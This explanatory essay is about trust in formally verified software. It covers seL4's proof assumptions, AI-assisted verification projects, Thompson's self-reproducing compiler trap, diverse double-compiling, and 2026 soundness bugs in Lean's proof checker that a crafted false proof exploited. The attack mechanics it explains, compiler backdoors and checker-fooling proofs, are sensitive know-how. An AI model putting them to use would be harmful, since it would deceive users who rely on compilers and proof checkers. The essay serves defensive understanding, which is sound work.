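Researchers at UNSW Sydney and ETH Zürich have since built these features into Cheshire, an open design based on the RISC-V instruction set. One new instruction, fence.t, clears all of a processor core's internal stores and waits until a set time. The large shared cache can be divided into parts of different sizes, which the kernel can empty separately.

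By 2026, the UNSW group had written formal definitions of the hardware requirements and was working them into seL4's existing proofs, but had not finished proving that the kernel enforces time protection. Sison reports that hardware commands make the proof feasible, but that some software substitutes cannot feasibly be verified without an exact model of how each cache chooses what to discard. The finished proof would hold only if the processor met the new requirements, and most current processors lack at least some of the necessary features.

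## Formally verified kernels and the assumptions left over

seL4, the kernel that the UNSW group is extending with time protection, is the best-known last layer that people trust because of a mathematical proof. Formal verification means proving, with a computer checking every step, that a program or design meets a written specification. Testers can try a kernel on only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs, whereas a proof covers all of them.

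seL4 is a microkernel. It manages memory, processor time and communication between programs, and leaves file systems, network software and most device drivers to ordinary programs running on top of it. This keeps it small. Gerwin Klein, one of the leaders of the proof, counted 7,500 lines of C in 2009, in an explanation that Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, quote at length. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) puts the effort of verifying the kernel at 20 person-years, which works out at about 375 lines per person per year. The later proof of confidentiality took further work. The seL4 project now counts about 10,000 lines of verified code.

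### From the specification to the machine code

The proofs connect three descriptions of the same kernel:

1. The abstract specification sets out what each kernel call should do, but leaves open how.
2. The C code is what the programmers wrote. The proof of functional correctness, finished in 2009, establishes that it never does anything the specification doesn't allow.
3. The binary is the machine code that the processor runs. For some processors, an automatic tool proves that the binary does what the C code does.

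Suppose the specification of a toy kernel lets a call return any free block of memory. If blocks 3, 5 and 8 are free, it allows three answers. C code that always picks the lowest number returns 3, which is one of them. To prove the code correct, the verifier has to show that the code's answer is among the allowed ones in every possible state of the computer. Anything true of all the allowed answers is then true of the code's answer. No allowed answer is a block already in use, so the code can never hand out such a block.

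The seL4 team used this to prove security properties of the specification, which is much simpler than the code, and then apply them to the code. Integrity means a program cannot change data without authorisation. Availability means it cannot interfere with other programs' access to resources, and confidentiality means it cannot learn their information.

A proof of confidentiality carries over from a specification to the code only if the specification settles details such as what a call leaves in registers. If the toy specification allows a call to leave any value in a certain register, code that leaves another program's password there satisfies the specification but leaks the password.

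The proof step from C to binary means that users no longer have to trust the compiler. If the compiler mistranslates a line, the proof tool should fail to find a proof, which exposes the mistake before anybody runs the kernel. The tool relies partly on two automatic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, which the project considers less trustworthy than Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant it used for the other steps.

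The security theorems apply only to a correctly configured system. Integrity, for instance, cannot hold between two programs if the designer gave each write access to the other's memory. For some configurations, the project therefore provides a formal language for describing who may access what, and a verified program that sets up the system to match at startup.

Each seL4 proof, like Green Hills's certificate, applies to one version of the kernel on one type of processor, and few configurations have every proof. Proofcraft (2026), the company that now does much of the verification, announced in August that it had proved confidentiality on 64-bit Arm processors, having proved functional correctness in 2024 and integrity in 2025. In June it had finished the functional-correctness proof for seL4's mixed-criticality version on RISC-V. That version is for machines such as cars, where critical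 and less critical programs share a processor under real-time deadlines. It changed so much of the kernel that the proof took years, and Proofcraft still has to port the proof to 64-bit Arm.

### The project's list of assumptions

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true of the real machine for the theorems to apply to it.

C cannot express everything a kernel does when it takes over from a user program or hands the processor back, so seL4 contains some handwritten assembly, about 340 lines in the Arm version. The team assumes that this assembly is correct. If one line restored a register from the wrong place, the C code could handle a call correctly and the calling program would still resume with another program's data.

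The hardware has to behave as the formal model predicts. In the model, a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. Murray and van Oorschot point out that row-hammer attacks break this rule. The attacker's program accesses its own memory so frequently that bits flip in neighbouring cells. If one of those bits is in a table of permissions, the program may gain access that the kernel never granted, without making a request that the kernel could have refused. Cosmic rays can also flip bits, but at random.

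The assembly code must correctly manage the caches and the TLB, a small store of recently used address translations. If the kernel takes a page of memory away from a program but the old translation stays in the TLB, the program can keep reading the page after its access has ended in the model.

About 1,200 lines of boot code bring the kernel into its first consistent state. The main proof shows that if the state is consistent before a kernel call, it is consistent afterwards, so it relies on the boot code to set up a consistent state. If the boot code mistakenly gave two programs overlapping memory, the verified code would preserve the overlap. The project proved an earlier version of the boot code correct, but only down to a detailed executable specification. The boot code built into the chip must also have loaded the right kernel.

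The kernel's own reads and writes go through the same virtual memory translation that it manages for other programs, so an error in a translation table could send a kernel write to the wrong place. The team proved a set of conditions meant to prevent this, but the proof assistant doesn't check that the set is complete. The project acknowledges that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

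seL4 allows direct memory access, which the SUE's designers banned, but its proofs hold only if no device misuses that access. A faulty driver could give a network card the wrong address and cause it to overwrite the kernel. The project therefore requires the drivers for such devices to be formally verified if the proofs are to hold. This may be the most expensive assumption for product developers to satisfy, because the drivers become part of the trusted computing base and the kernel's developers didn't write them.

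The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every route by which information can travel. The project acknowledges that this is false because the model omits timing channels, so the proof doesn't rule out leaks through them. Functional correctness and integrity don't depend on this assumption. The omission therefore matters for a system that guards encryption keys, but not for one that only has to keep a faulty program from corrupting a critical one.

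The team also assumes that the underlying logic is consistent and that Isabelle/HOL checked the proof correctly, but considers these assumptions much less likely to be wrong than the others on the list.

### Whether a shorter list is progress

seL4 presents its assumptions as an advantage. Anyone who assesses the kernel can examine a few small, specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code. The last layer is still unwatched, but the doubt about it has moved from the code to a list of statements.

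The line counts partly support the claim. The assembly and boot code total about 1,540 lines, which a few people can review by hand, and the project reports that they have done so thoroughly. But the list also includes the assumption that the hardware works correctly, which covers an entire processor, so a short list can still contain most of the risk.

The record of defects is better evidence that the proof made a difference. According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, despite more than 15 years of use and hundreds of tests for every change. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the parts that depend on assumptions about the hardware and the compiler, and they found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, such as the multicore version. The verified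 part is by far the largest, so if the proof had made little difference, some of the defects should have turned up there too.

The list of assumptions can also be shortened. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. The proof starts with the bytes of the compiled kernel when the computer powers on. It covers the boot code, the assembly code, the TLB and direct memory access by the disk controller, all of which seL4's users have to take on trust. Users of the verified xv6 still have to trust the proof checker and a formal model of the computer.

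That model can be wrong as well. While working on the proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in RISC-V International's official model of a RISC-V processor core. They also tested their complete model against a software emulator, a commercial circuit board and a simulation of an open processor design. Each test ran some short assembly code and recorded the contents of a page of memory. They then had to prove that the model could produce the same contents. If a real machine produced a result that the model excluded, the theorem would not cover that machine. Such tests can expose a bad model but cannot show that a model is right about untested cases.

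Murray and van Oorschot raise the more basic difficulty that some assumptions are buried so deep in a model that nobody thinks to list them. For example, a program might read item i of an array only after checking that i is less than the array's length. A verifier could have proved that this program affects only those parts of the data cache that its own variables can occupy. The proof would have been valid, but the Spectre attack, published in January 2018, showed that its conclusion can be false on a real processor. Many processors guess the result of the check and read the item before the check finishes, so a value of i beyond the end of the array can leave traces elsewhere in the cache. The verifier would have assumed, without writing it down, that processors don't do this.

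Murray and van Oorschot found a smaller mismatch in a model of Arm processors that other researchers had used for proofs about isolation. Arm's manual describes some results as unknown and allows them to vary from moment to moment, but the model treats each such result as a fixed but unknown value. They thought this was harmless for the isolation proofs, but somebody could use the same model to prove that an instruction always returns the same unknown value, which may be false of every chip on the market. To find the mismatch, they had to examine about 7,000 lines of definitions.

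Software beneath a verified program can fail in the same way. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me, describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The fuzzing revealed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the support code that the program needs to run. Lean is the language used to write and verify this version of zlib.

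A proof can also restrict how people use a system. Until June 2026, seL4's proofs of confidentiality required a timetable compiled into the kernel, which fixed how much processor time each group of programs received for as long as the system ran. Proofcraft then relaxed this requirement, so that a system can, for example, use long time slices while virtual machines are starting and short ones afterwards. Murray and van Oorschot call proof a brittle form of assurance because of such restrictions. A designer who breaks one of them loses the whole guarantee, because the theorem no longer applies.

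Many people never read the assumptions behind seL4's proofs, which Murray and van Oorschot compare to the fine print of an insurance policy. In February 2018, they counted over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside phrases such as "unhackable" or "bug free", even though one of the top search results explained why the proofs do not justify such claims.

The claim of progress is well supported for seL4's C code. A designer who chooses seL4 as a last layer can largely stop reviewing that code and spend the time on drivers, boot code and the choice of processor. The proof doesn't make the processor any more reliable, so the designer still needs some other reason to trust the hardware.

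### The specification gap

A program can meet its specification and still do the wrong thing, as the monitor on Flight 903 did. The program may do anything the specification doesn't rule out.

Reading the specification carefully is the obvious remedy, but it takes expertise. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

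The theorem about xv6 is easier to read, and it shows what even a good specification can leave open. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that if a user types "echo hello world", the computer can output only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. This is a strong result for one short statement, since it covers the kernel, the program that reads the user's commands and the echo program, and it holds through any sequence of power failures.

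But a computer that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem, because the theorem limits what the output can be without requiring any. Kaashoek and Zeldovich dealt with this by running xv6 in an emulator and seeing that it printed the words.

The theorem also doesn't restrict the computer's output after some commands. If the user types "echo xx > /sh", the computer writes the letters "xx" over the program that reads commands. From then on the theorem permits any output, even after a restart, although the kernel still protects its own data. The theorem doesn't cover confidentiality either, so it wouldn't rule out a version of xv6 in which one program could learn another's password.

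A specification can also look correct when it is wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example from mathematics, a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, although Lean accepts it as well-formed.

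A mistake that makes a statement false is easy to notice, because nobody can prove the statement. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous. Suppose somebody stating Fermat's theorem in Lean had accidentally required a, b and c to be odd. Then aⁿ + bⁿ would be even and cⁿ would be odd, so the two could never be equal, and a student could prove the statement in a minute. Lean would accept the proof, though it would establish almost nothing about Fermat's theorem.

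Some published formal proofs prove the wrong statement. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of those cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that Lean had checked the code could easily assume so.

Developers of verified software face the same confusion. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for formal verification. Cryspen's reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), stresses the need to state precisely what has been proved, against which specification, and what the proof assumes. The company began rewriting its documentation to make this clearer.

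Testing can find gaps of this kind, even in a program with a complete proof. The seL4 project still tests its verified code, partly to confirm that each kernel call does what the developers intended when they wrote the specification.

### What AI has changed

Language models have made proofs far less work to write. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the xv6 kernel in 102 days, including the time to build their verification framework from scratch. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, not many fewer than seL4 had in 2009. They wrote the proof with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it runs to about 1.6 million lines. seL4 took 20 person-years, and although the comparison is rough because seL4 also has a proof of confidentiality, that extra proof can't explain such a large difference.

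The two researchers didn't have to read the proof, because the proof checker, Rocq, checked it. But they had to work out the overall plan, and they were heavily involved in designing the specifications that connect its parts. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind applied a team of AI agents to libsignal, the widely used reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in Signal (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026). One agent, guided by people, wrote specifications in Lean. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's proof checker confirmed that it matched the approved specification. The specified properties include forward secrecy, which means that stealing current keys doesn't expose earlier messages, and post-compromise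 security, which means that a conversation can become secure again after a break-in.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in four weeks. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a formal description of the machine code for 64-bit Arm processors. That is more than twice the length of seL4's verified code, though the description of the machine code could be reused for other programs.

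*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Google's account, which says that human experts reviewed every specification. Agents then audited the result and marked 1% of the codebase for people to look at again, or 65,000 lines if that figure refers to the full 6.5 million. One of Schneier's readers asked who would read six million lines of proof. As with xv6, nobody needs to read the proof as long as the proof checker works.

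EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the researchers verified a small command-line program that uses libsignal to set up conversations between two people and exchange messages. This doesn't establish that Signal as a whole is secure. The researchers left out key generation, so if a phone generated predictable keys, an eavesdropper could read everything without contradicting the proofs.

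To check that their specifications weren't too weak, the researchers also put two long-corrected bugs back into test versions of the program, and the agents proved that each version violated one of the security theorems. A specification that allowed those bugs would have failed this check, but one that passed could still allow a mistake that nobody has made yet.

Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem avoided much of the work of writing specifications. In October 2026 they reported proofs for 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Each library already had fuzz tests, short programs that feed it generated data and report any crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had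 to prove that no input would cause a failure, whereas a fuzzer can only try inputs one at a time.

The proofs came to about 180 million lines, with around 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs. The proofs show that each program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed check, when run on a modelled RISC-V computer with Linux.

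This method did not require a new specification for each library. Anyone who wants to rely on a proof still has to read the general definition of a failure, the model of the computer, and the test program, which shows which functions are called. The proof does not cover functions that the test never calls.

The specification that allows this convenience is modest. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would pass, unless the test happened to check the contents. Claude also proved a stronger result, that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. That standard is written in English, so somebody has to compare it with the formal version line by line.

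## Trust in compilers and proof checkers

Programmers review source code, but the computer runs the machine code that a compiler makes from it. A malicious compiler can add instructions that no reviewer of the source will see. Few programs have a proof that the compiler translated them correctly, though seL4 has one for some processors.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built such a compiler. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), he explained it in three stages:

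1. A program can print an exact copy of its own source code. One way is to store most of the program as a piece of text and print that text twice, once as data and once as code. The program can carry any amount of extra code and will copy that too.

2. A compiler can know things that its source code doesn't mention. Programmers wrote the C compiler in C itself. Suppose they want the symbol \v to stand for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The existing compiler doesn't recognise \v, so they first write the number 11 into the source and compile it. The new compiler recognises \v, so they can replace the 11 in the source with \v. The number now appears nowhere in the source, but each compiler passes it on to the next.

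3. A compiler can pass on a trap in the same way. Thompson's compiler recognised the source of the Unix login program and made it accept an extra password. Anybody who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second trap. It recognised the source of the compiler itself and inserted both traps, using a self-copying program like the one in stage 1. He compiled this version, installed it, and removed the traps from the source.

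After that, anybody who recompiled the clean source got another corrupted compiler. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He could have corrupted any other program that handles programs, such as the loader that puts them into memory or the microcode inside a processor. The corruption would be harder to find at lower levels.

Thompson also tried the attack on real users. Wheeler recounts in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that a bug made the compiler grow by one byte each time somebody recompiled it. The users noticed and experimented until they broke the self-copying part, though Thompson isn't sure they ever understood what they had found.

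Criminals have since attacked compilers too. A virus discovered in 2009 modified installations of the Delphi compiler, which then infected every program it compiled. In 2015, attackers persuaded app developers to use a doctored copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software, and by one estimate it added malicious code to more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler developed a way to detect Thompson's attack from an idea of the programmer Henry Spencer. It uses a second compiler to check the first. Call the suspect compiler A, its source code S, and the second compiler T. In the simplest case, A's makers say that they produced it by compiling S with an earlier copy of A:

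1. Compile S with A. The result should be identical to A, bit for bit. This confirms that the process is repeatable, but a compiler like Thompson's also passes, because it reinserts its traps.
2. Compile S with T, and call the result X. X's machine code differs from A's, because T translates programs in its own way. But X should behave as S prescribes.
3. Compile S again, this time with X, and call the result Y.
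4. Compare Y with A. They should be identical.

Suppose the rules in S translate "add" into the machine code 17, whereas T translates it into 90. X then contains 90 wherever S has "add". But X follows the rules in S, so when it compiles S, it writes 17 in those places. If A is free of Thompson's traps, it also has 17 there, because a compiler that followed the same rules produced it. If A contained the traps, it would include code that neither S nor T had supplied, so it would not match Y.

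Many compilers were compiled by a different "parent" compiler, often an older version. In that case, T compiles the parent's source, and the resulting compiler compiles S. Wheeler's first paper on the method, in 2005, didn't cover this case, but his 2009 dissertation does.

The method has three requirements. First, T must be able to compile the source, including any non-standard language features it uses. Second, the compiler that the source describes must be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input. A compiler that writes the time into its output would fail the comparison unless the tester controlled for that. Third, neither T nor the computer and programs used in the test may contain a trap that affects the test's result.

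The third condition is weaker than trusting T completely. T can be slow, and Wheeler notes that it can even be malicious in ways that don't affect the test. The defender also chooses T, perhaps years after the attack, and can write a new compiler for the purpose. Switching from A to T would make T the new last layer, whereas double-compiling means an attacker has to corrupt both. Shared mistakes like those Knight and Leveson found are a smaller problem here, since two teams are very unlikely to write the same self-copying trap by accident.

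Wheeler tried the method on four compilers: a small C compiler, a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted version of the Lisp compiler, and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry. The method detected the corrupted one. He also wrote a formal proof that, if the conditions hold and the files match, the machine code corresponds to the source.

A match allows people to review the source instead of the machine code, but they still have to review it. In 2016, developers found that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding calls to a data-collection service to the programs it compiled. Double-compiling typically can't detect such behaviour, because a compiler would still pass if its source openly included it.

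The first public use by anyone but Wheeler was a test of GNU Mes, a small C compiler. The testers compiled it on three operating systems with three major versions of GCC and got identical files each time. Wheeler welcomed the result but thought it added only limited confidence. The second compilers were all versions of GCC, and the systems shared many components, so one old trap in GCC could have affected all three. The testers later added a different compiler, tcc.

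### Building everything from 357 bytes

Another defence is to start without a compiler. Guix is an operating system whose developers want to build every program in it from source. In 2023, Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* reported that all of the system's more than 22,000 packages could be traced back to one 357-byte program.

The program, hex0, translates pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes and skips comments. Given the line "B0 01 # put 1 in register AL", it would output the bytes B0 and 01, which are a valid instruction for an x86 processor. The source of hex0 consists of such lines, so hex0 can build itself. The translation is so direct that Guix counts the 357 bytes as source code. A reader could check all 714 digits against the processor's manual.

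Each program in the chain then builds a slightly more capable one. hex0 builds hex1, and a few more steps lead to M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple form of C. M2-Planet and its tools build Mes, which starts the usual chain of C compilers. A trap like Thompson's has to be hidden in an existing compiler, and this chain starts without one.

But the seed can't run by itself, so its 357 bytes are only a small part of what a user has to trust. A message quoted by Orians (2021), in *wip-full-source-bootstrap*, describes a related project that needed only the seed, an optional second seed of 737 bytes, and any Unix-type operating-system kernel. Somebody compiled that kernel with an ordinary compiler, and a corrupted kernel could recognise the bootstrap files and change them as they are written. According to the same message, Guix's version relied on Guile, a much larger program, to run the steps.

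### Small proof checkers

Mathematical proofs offer a better way to keep a complicated program out of the trusted computing base. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anybody can check the answer 83 and 97 in a minute. Likewise, a person, a search program or a language model can use any method to find a formal proof, and users don't have to trust the finder as long as a small program checks that every step follows the rules of the logic.

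The proof checker is then the last layer. Its developers usually call it the kernel, though it is unrelated to an operating-system kernel. Apart from the specification gap, confidence in the libsignal proofs depends largely on Lean's checker. A single flaw in the checker can destroy that confidence. In the logics these systems use, anything follows from a contradiction, so an unsound checker, meaning one that accepts even one false statement, can be made to accept any statement.

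Designers protect the checker in two ways. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) defends the older one, which Robin Milner introduced with the programming language ML. ML lets a programmer define an abstract type, whose values only certain functions can create. In proof assistants such as HOL Light and Paulson's own Isabelle, "theorem" is an abstract type and the functions are the rules of the logic. One function takes the theorems "if A then B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". A program that searches for proofs can call these functions in any order, but it can't create a theorem any other way. The system doesn't need to store the steps of a proof, because the theorem can't be created without carrying them out.

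Lean and Rocq store the entire proof as an object, which the checker reads from beginning to end. Anybody can then export the proof and recheck it with another program on another machine, though this takes a lot of space and time. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, includes a 5.9 GB export of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. In November 2026, the official checker needed about 34 minutes of processor time and 9.9 GB of memory to check it.

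Representing theorems as an abstract type avoids the need to store proofs, but it relies on ML's compiler and runtime. Theorems sit in the same memory as the untrusted search programs, and only the rules of the language prevent those programs from creating a theorem without proving it. If the proof is stored, a checker can instead verify it in isolation from those programs.

### The bugs of 2026

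Lean's developers wanted a simple checker from the start, partly because of repeated reports of unsound versions of Rocq. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) describes an independent checker he wrote in Lean itself and traces how the official one became more complicated. Nobody ever reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's checker. For Lean 4, the developers added fast arithmetic for large numbers and built-in support for more kinds of definition, and these features introduced some bugs. Verifying Lean4Lean exposed one of them.

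In 2026, AI systems made such bugs much easier to find. A report in March described seven bugs that people had found in Rocq's checker with AI help. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin discovered with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use the bug to get any statement accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the checker, where it already had more direct ways to cheat. The bug did not affect the recommended procedure for checking proofs from untrusted authors.

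Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean's official checker accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in the language Rust.

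The disproof was false. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited the way the checker handled nested inductive types. An inductive type builds objects out of simpler ones. For example, a tree could be either a leaf or a branch with a list of smaller trees. This type is nested because the smaller trees are inside a list. In some nested definitions, the checker dropped an unused part before checking it. A proof could put a meaningless expression there and derive a contradiction from it.

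nanoda did check that part, but it had an unrelated gap, a name that it failed to verify in another kind of expression. The disproof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted exactly where the official checker didn't look. nanoda's developers had fixed their gap a week before anybody reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

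The two bugs had nothing in common, so this problem differs from the shared mistakes of independent programmers. A randomly chosen proof would almost never have triggered both bugs, but someone writing a proof can deliberately look for one that does. Multiplying the checkers' failure rates would badly overstate the protection against such a person.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour and released it the same day. Lean (2026) advised people who check proofs from untrusted authors to update nanoda as well.

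Ordinary users would not have run into the bug by accident, because Lean's front end, which translates what people type into the checker's language, would have rejected the expression. The disproof bypassed the front end by sending its definition directly to the checker. Some people therefore suggested restricting the programs that can do this. de Moura, who created Lean, called the idea misguided, because an attacker could also write the stored files directly, and a checker should never rely on an untrusted component to prevent bad input. The same reasoning led James Anderson to require that a reference monitor check every access.

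Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search the official checker for more programming mistakes. By 1 August, he had found some and Lean's developers had fixed them. This time nanoda caught every one. The developers also began running nanoda by default on their public service for comparing proofs, and updating it daily. They published a second account of the search on 24 August.

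In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem short enough to fit in a margin, and Lean marked it as correct. According to *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the fault was in a basic function for cutting up text, not in the checker. The company had found the fault while testing GPT-5.6 for code review. Users see only the mark on the screen, so the software around a sound checker can still mislead them.

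### The October release

In October, Lean's developers released a version that comes with four additional checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new command that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the checking process can access. In its strictest mode, the command runs all the checkers and a version of the official one that stops if its memory becomes corrupted.

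Two of the four are nanoda and Carneiro's Lean4Lean. The third, con-leche, is the first Lean checker written in Lean and proved consistent, meaning it can never accept a proof of a contradiction. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Con-leche is also faster than the official checker. On Mathlib, it executes about 31% fewer instructions and needs about 100 seconds with eight threads.

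The proof of con-leche covers the program as written in Lean, but an error in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make the compiled program accept a bad proof. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows con-leche's method. The Rust version, con-ron, is the fourth checker. A bad proof could get past both only if the compilers or runtimes of two different languages failed in compatible ways. De Moura considers it very unlikely that both contain the same bug. As the Collatz case showed, two different bugs can be enough, but an attacker would have much less to exploit here.

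Outsiders have written dozens of other checkers, in languages including Haskell, COBOL and Fortran. In late November, the Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 entries, some variants of one another, and tested them on 97 invalid proofs. The official checker rejected all 97. Six entries accepted the same invalid proof, so having more checkers doesn't guarantee that they make different mistakes.

### Whether second checkers help

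Two days after the Collatz bug became known, Paulson blamed such trouble on the design of Lean and Rocq, arguing that their checkers contain too much. Isabelle's checker has no built-in rules for inductive types, so its developers derive them from a few basic principles. To define a type of trees, they write an operation that takes a set of objects and adds everything that can be built from them in one step. They then prove that there is a smallest set to which the operation adds nothing new, and that set contains exactly the trees. Functions that call themselves need a similar construction, which Paulson describes as tedious. But all of this work happens outside the checker, so a mistake in it can make a proof fail and cannot cause a contradiction.

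Paulson also thinks stored proofs waste memory. Their supporters say a second program can recheck them, but he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own checker. He compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. With the Collatz disproof, the second checker also missed the error.

In a March essay, de Moura had already offered a counterexample from 2022, when nanoda caught an error in Lean's checker. In his August account, he doesn't mention Paulson but answers him on several points. He calls the Collatz bug an implementation error, not a flaw in Lean's theory. He maintains that independent checking still works, since the disproof needed two separate bugs and an outdated copy of nanoda. He also says stored proofs have the advantage that a checker can evaluate them alone, in its own process.

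De Moura has the better evidence on second checkers. One of them, nanoda, would have rejected every proof that exploited the bugs from the August search, including any written before the official checker was fixed. The search didn't find an accepted proof that nanoda then exposed, so Paulson can still say that second checkers rarely catch a bad proof in everyday use. But rechecking an important theorem takes little effort, and attackers now have AI tools that can find these bugs quickly.

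Paulson's point about size is harder to answer. Lean 4's bugs appeared along with features its developers had added to the checker, and Arthur Adjedj is now working on simpler checkers for Lean. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though few, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people who care most about soundness. The good record of those two systems is evidence that they are sound, but the evidence would be stronger if somebody had searched them for bugs with the same AI tools.

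### Gödel's limit

Verifying a proof checker doesn't end the regress, because some program has to check the proof that the checker is correct. For con-leche, that program was Lean's official checker, which had bugs. If it still contains a flaw, it could in principle have accepted a faulty proof about con-leche.

Other checkers can reduce this worry. The Lean Kernel Arena uses the con-leche project as a test case, and more than 20 entries accept it. One of them is con-leche itself, but its acceptance is weak evidence, because a checker that accepted everything would also accept its own proof.

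The logician Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem sets a deeper limit. A consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if a program can list its axioms. Lean's logic is such a system. An inconsistent system can prove everything, including the false statement that it is consistent. Carneiro therefore notes that nobody can directly prove in Lean anything that would imply Lean's unconditional soundness.

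The proof of con-leche avoids this limit by making an assumption. It shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, in three steps:

1. The model assigns a set to every type and an element of that set to every object of the type. It treats statements as types and their proofs as objects. A true statement gets a set with one element, and a false statement gets the empty set.
2. Claude proved that each definition or theorem that con-leche accepts fits into this model.
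3. If con-leche accepted a proof of a contradiction, the model would have to assign it an element of the empty set. The empty set has no elements, so this can't happen.

The argument is only as reliable as the set theory behind the model. Carneiro's earlier analysis of Lean used ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, plus the assumption that certain very large sets exist. Lean arranges its types in an endless series of levels, each containing the ones below it, and the model needs a larger set for each level. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that these sets exist. A still stronger theory could prove that ZFC with this assumption is consistent, but that theory would need its own consistency proof, and the regress would continue.

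People stop there because the proof of con-leche rules out programming mistakes in the checker itself and leaves an assumption that much of mathematics already makes or nearly makes. Mathematicians have studied ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, whereas programmers found several bugs in Lean's checker in one summer.

Proofs about the logic can also contain mistakes if they aren't checked by machine. Carneiro found an error in one of his earlier proofs about Lean's logic and had to turn several theorems back into conjectures. The error doesn't affect the argument for consistency, which can be made another way, but Lean4Lean needs some form of those theorems for its verification. De Moura expected that work to finish within a few months of the October release.

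A consistency proof also doesn't show that a checker is useful, since a checker that rejected every proof would be consistent. The arena's November tests showed that con-leche works in practice. It accepted 144 of 150 valid proofs and declined to judge the other six.

Candle, a version of HOL Light, is verified further down, to the machine code that the processor runs. Paulson calls it the ultimate choice for soundness. Its developers used CakeML, a verified compiler for a form of ML, and their proof covers the resulting machine code. Users therefore don't have to trust a compiler not to insert a trap like Thompson's. Gödel's theorem applies to Candle as well, so the proof assumes a set theory stronger than the logic that Candle checks. Another proof assistant, HOL4, checked the proof. Candle can't replace con-leche for Lean's users, because it checks proofs in a different logic.

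| Checker | What the proof covers | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| con-leche | The program as written in Lean | A set theory, the checker of its proof, Lean's compiler and runtime, the processor |
| con-ron | That the Rust program follows con-leche's method | The same set theory and proof checker, Aeneas, Rust's compiler and runtime, the processor |
| Candle | The program down to its machine code | A set theory, HOL4, the formal model of the processor, the processor |

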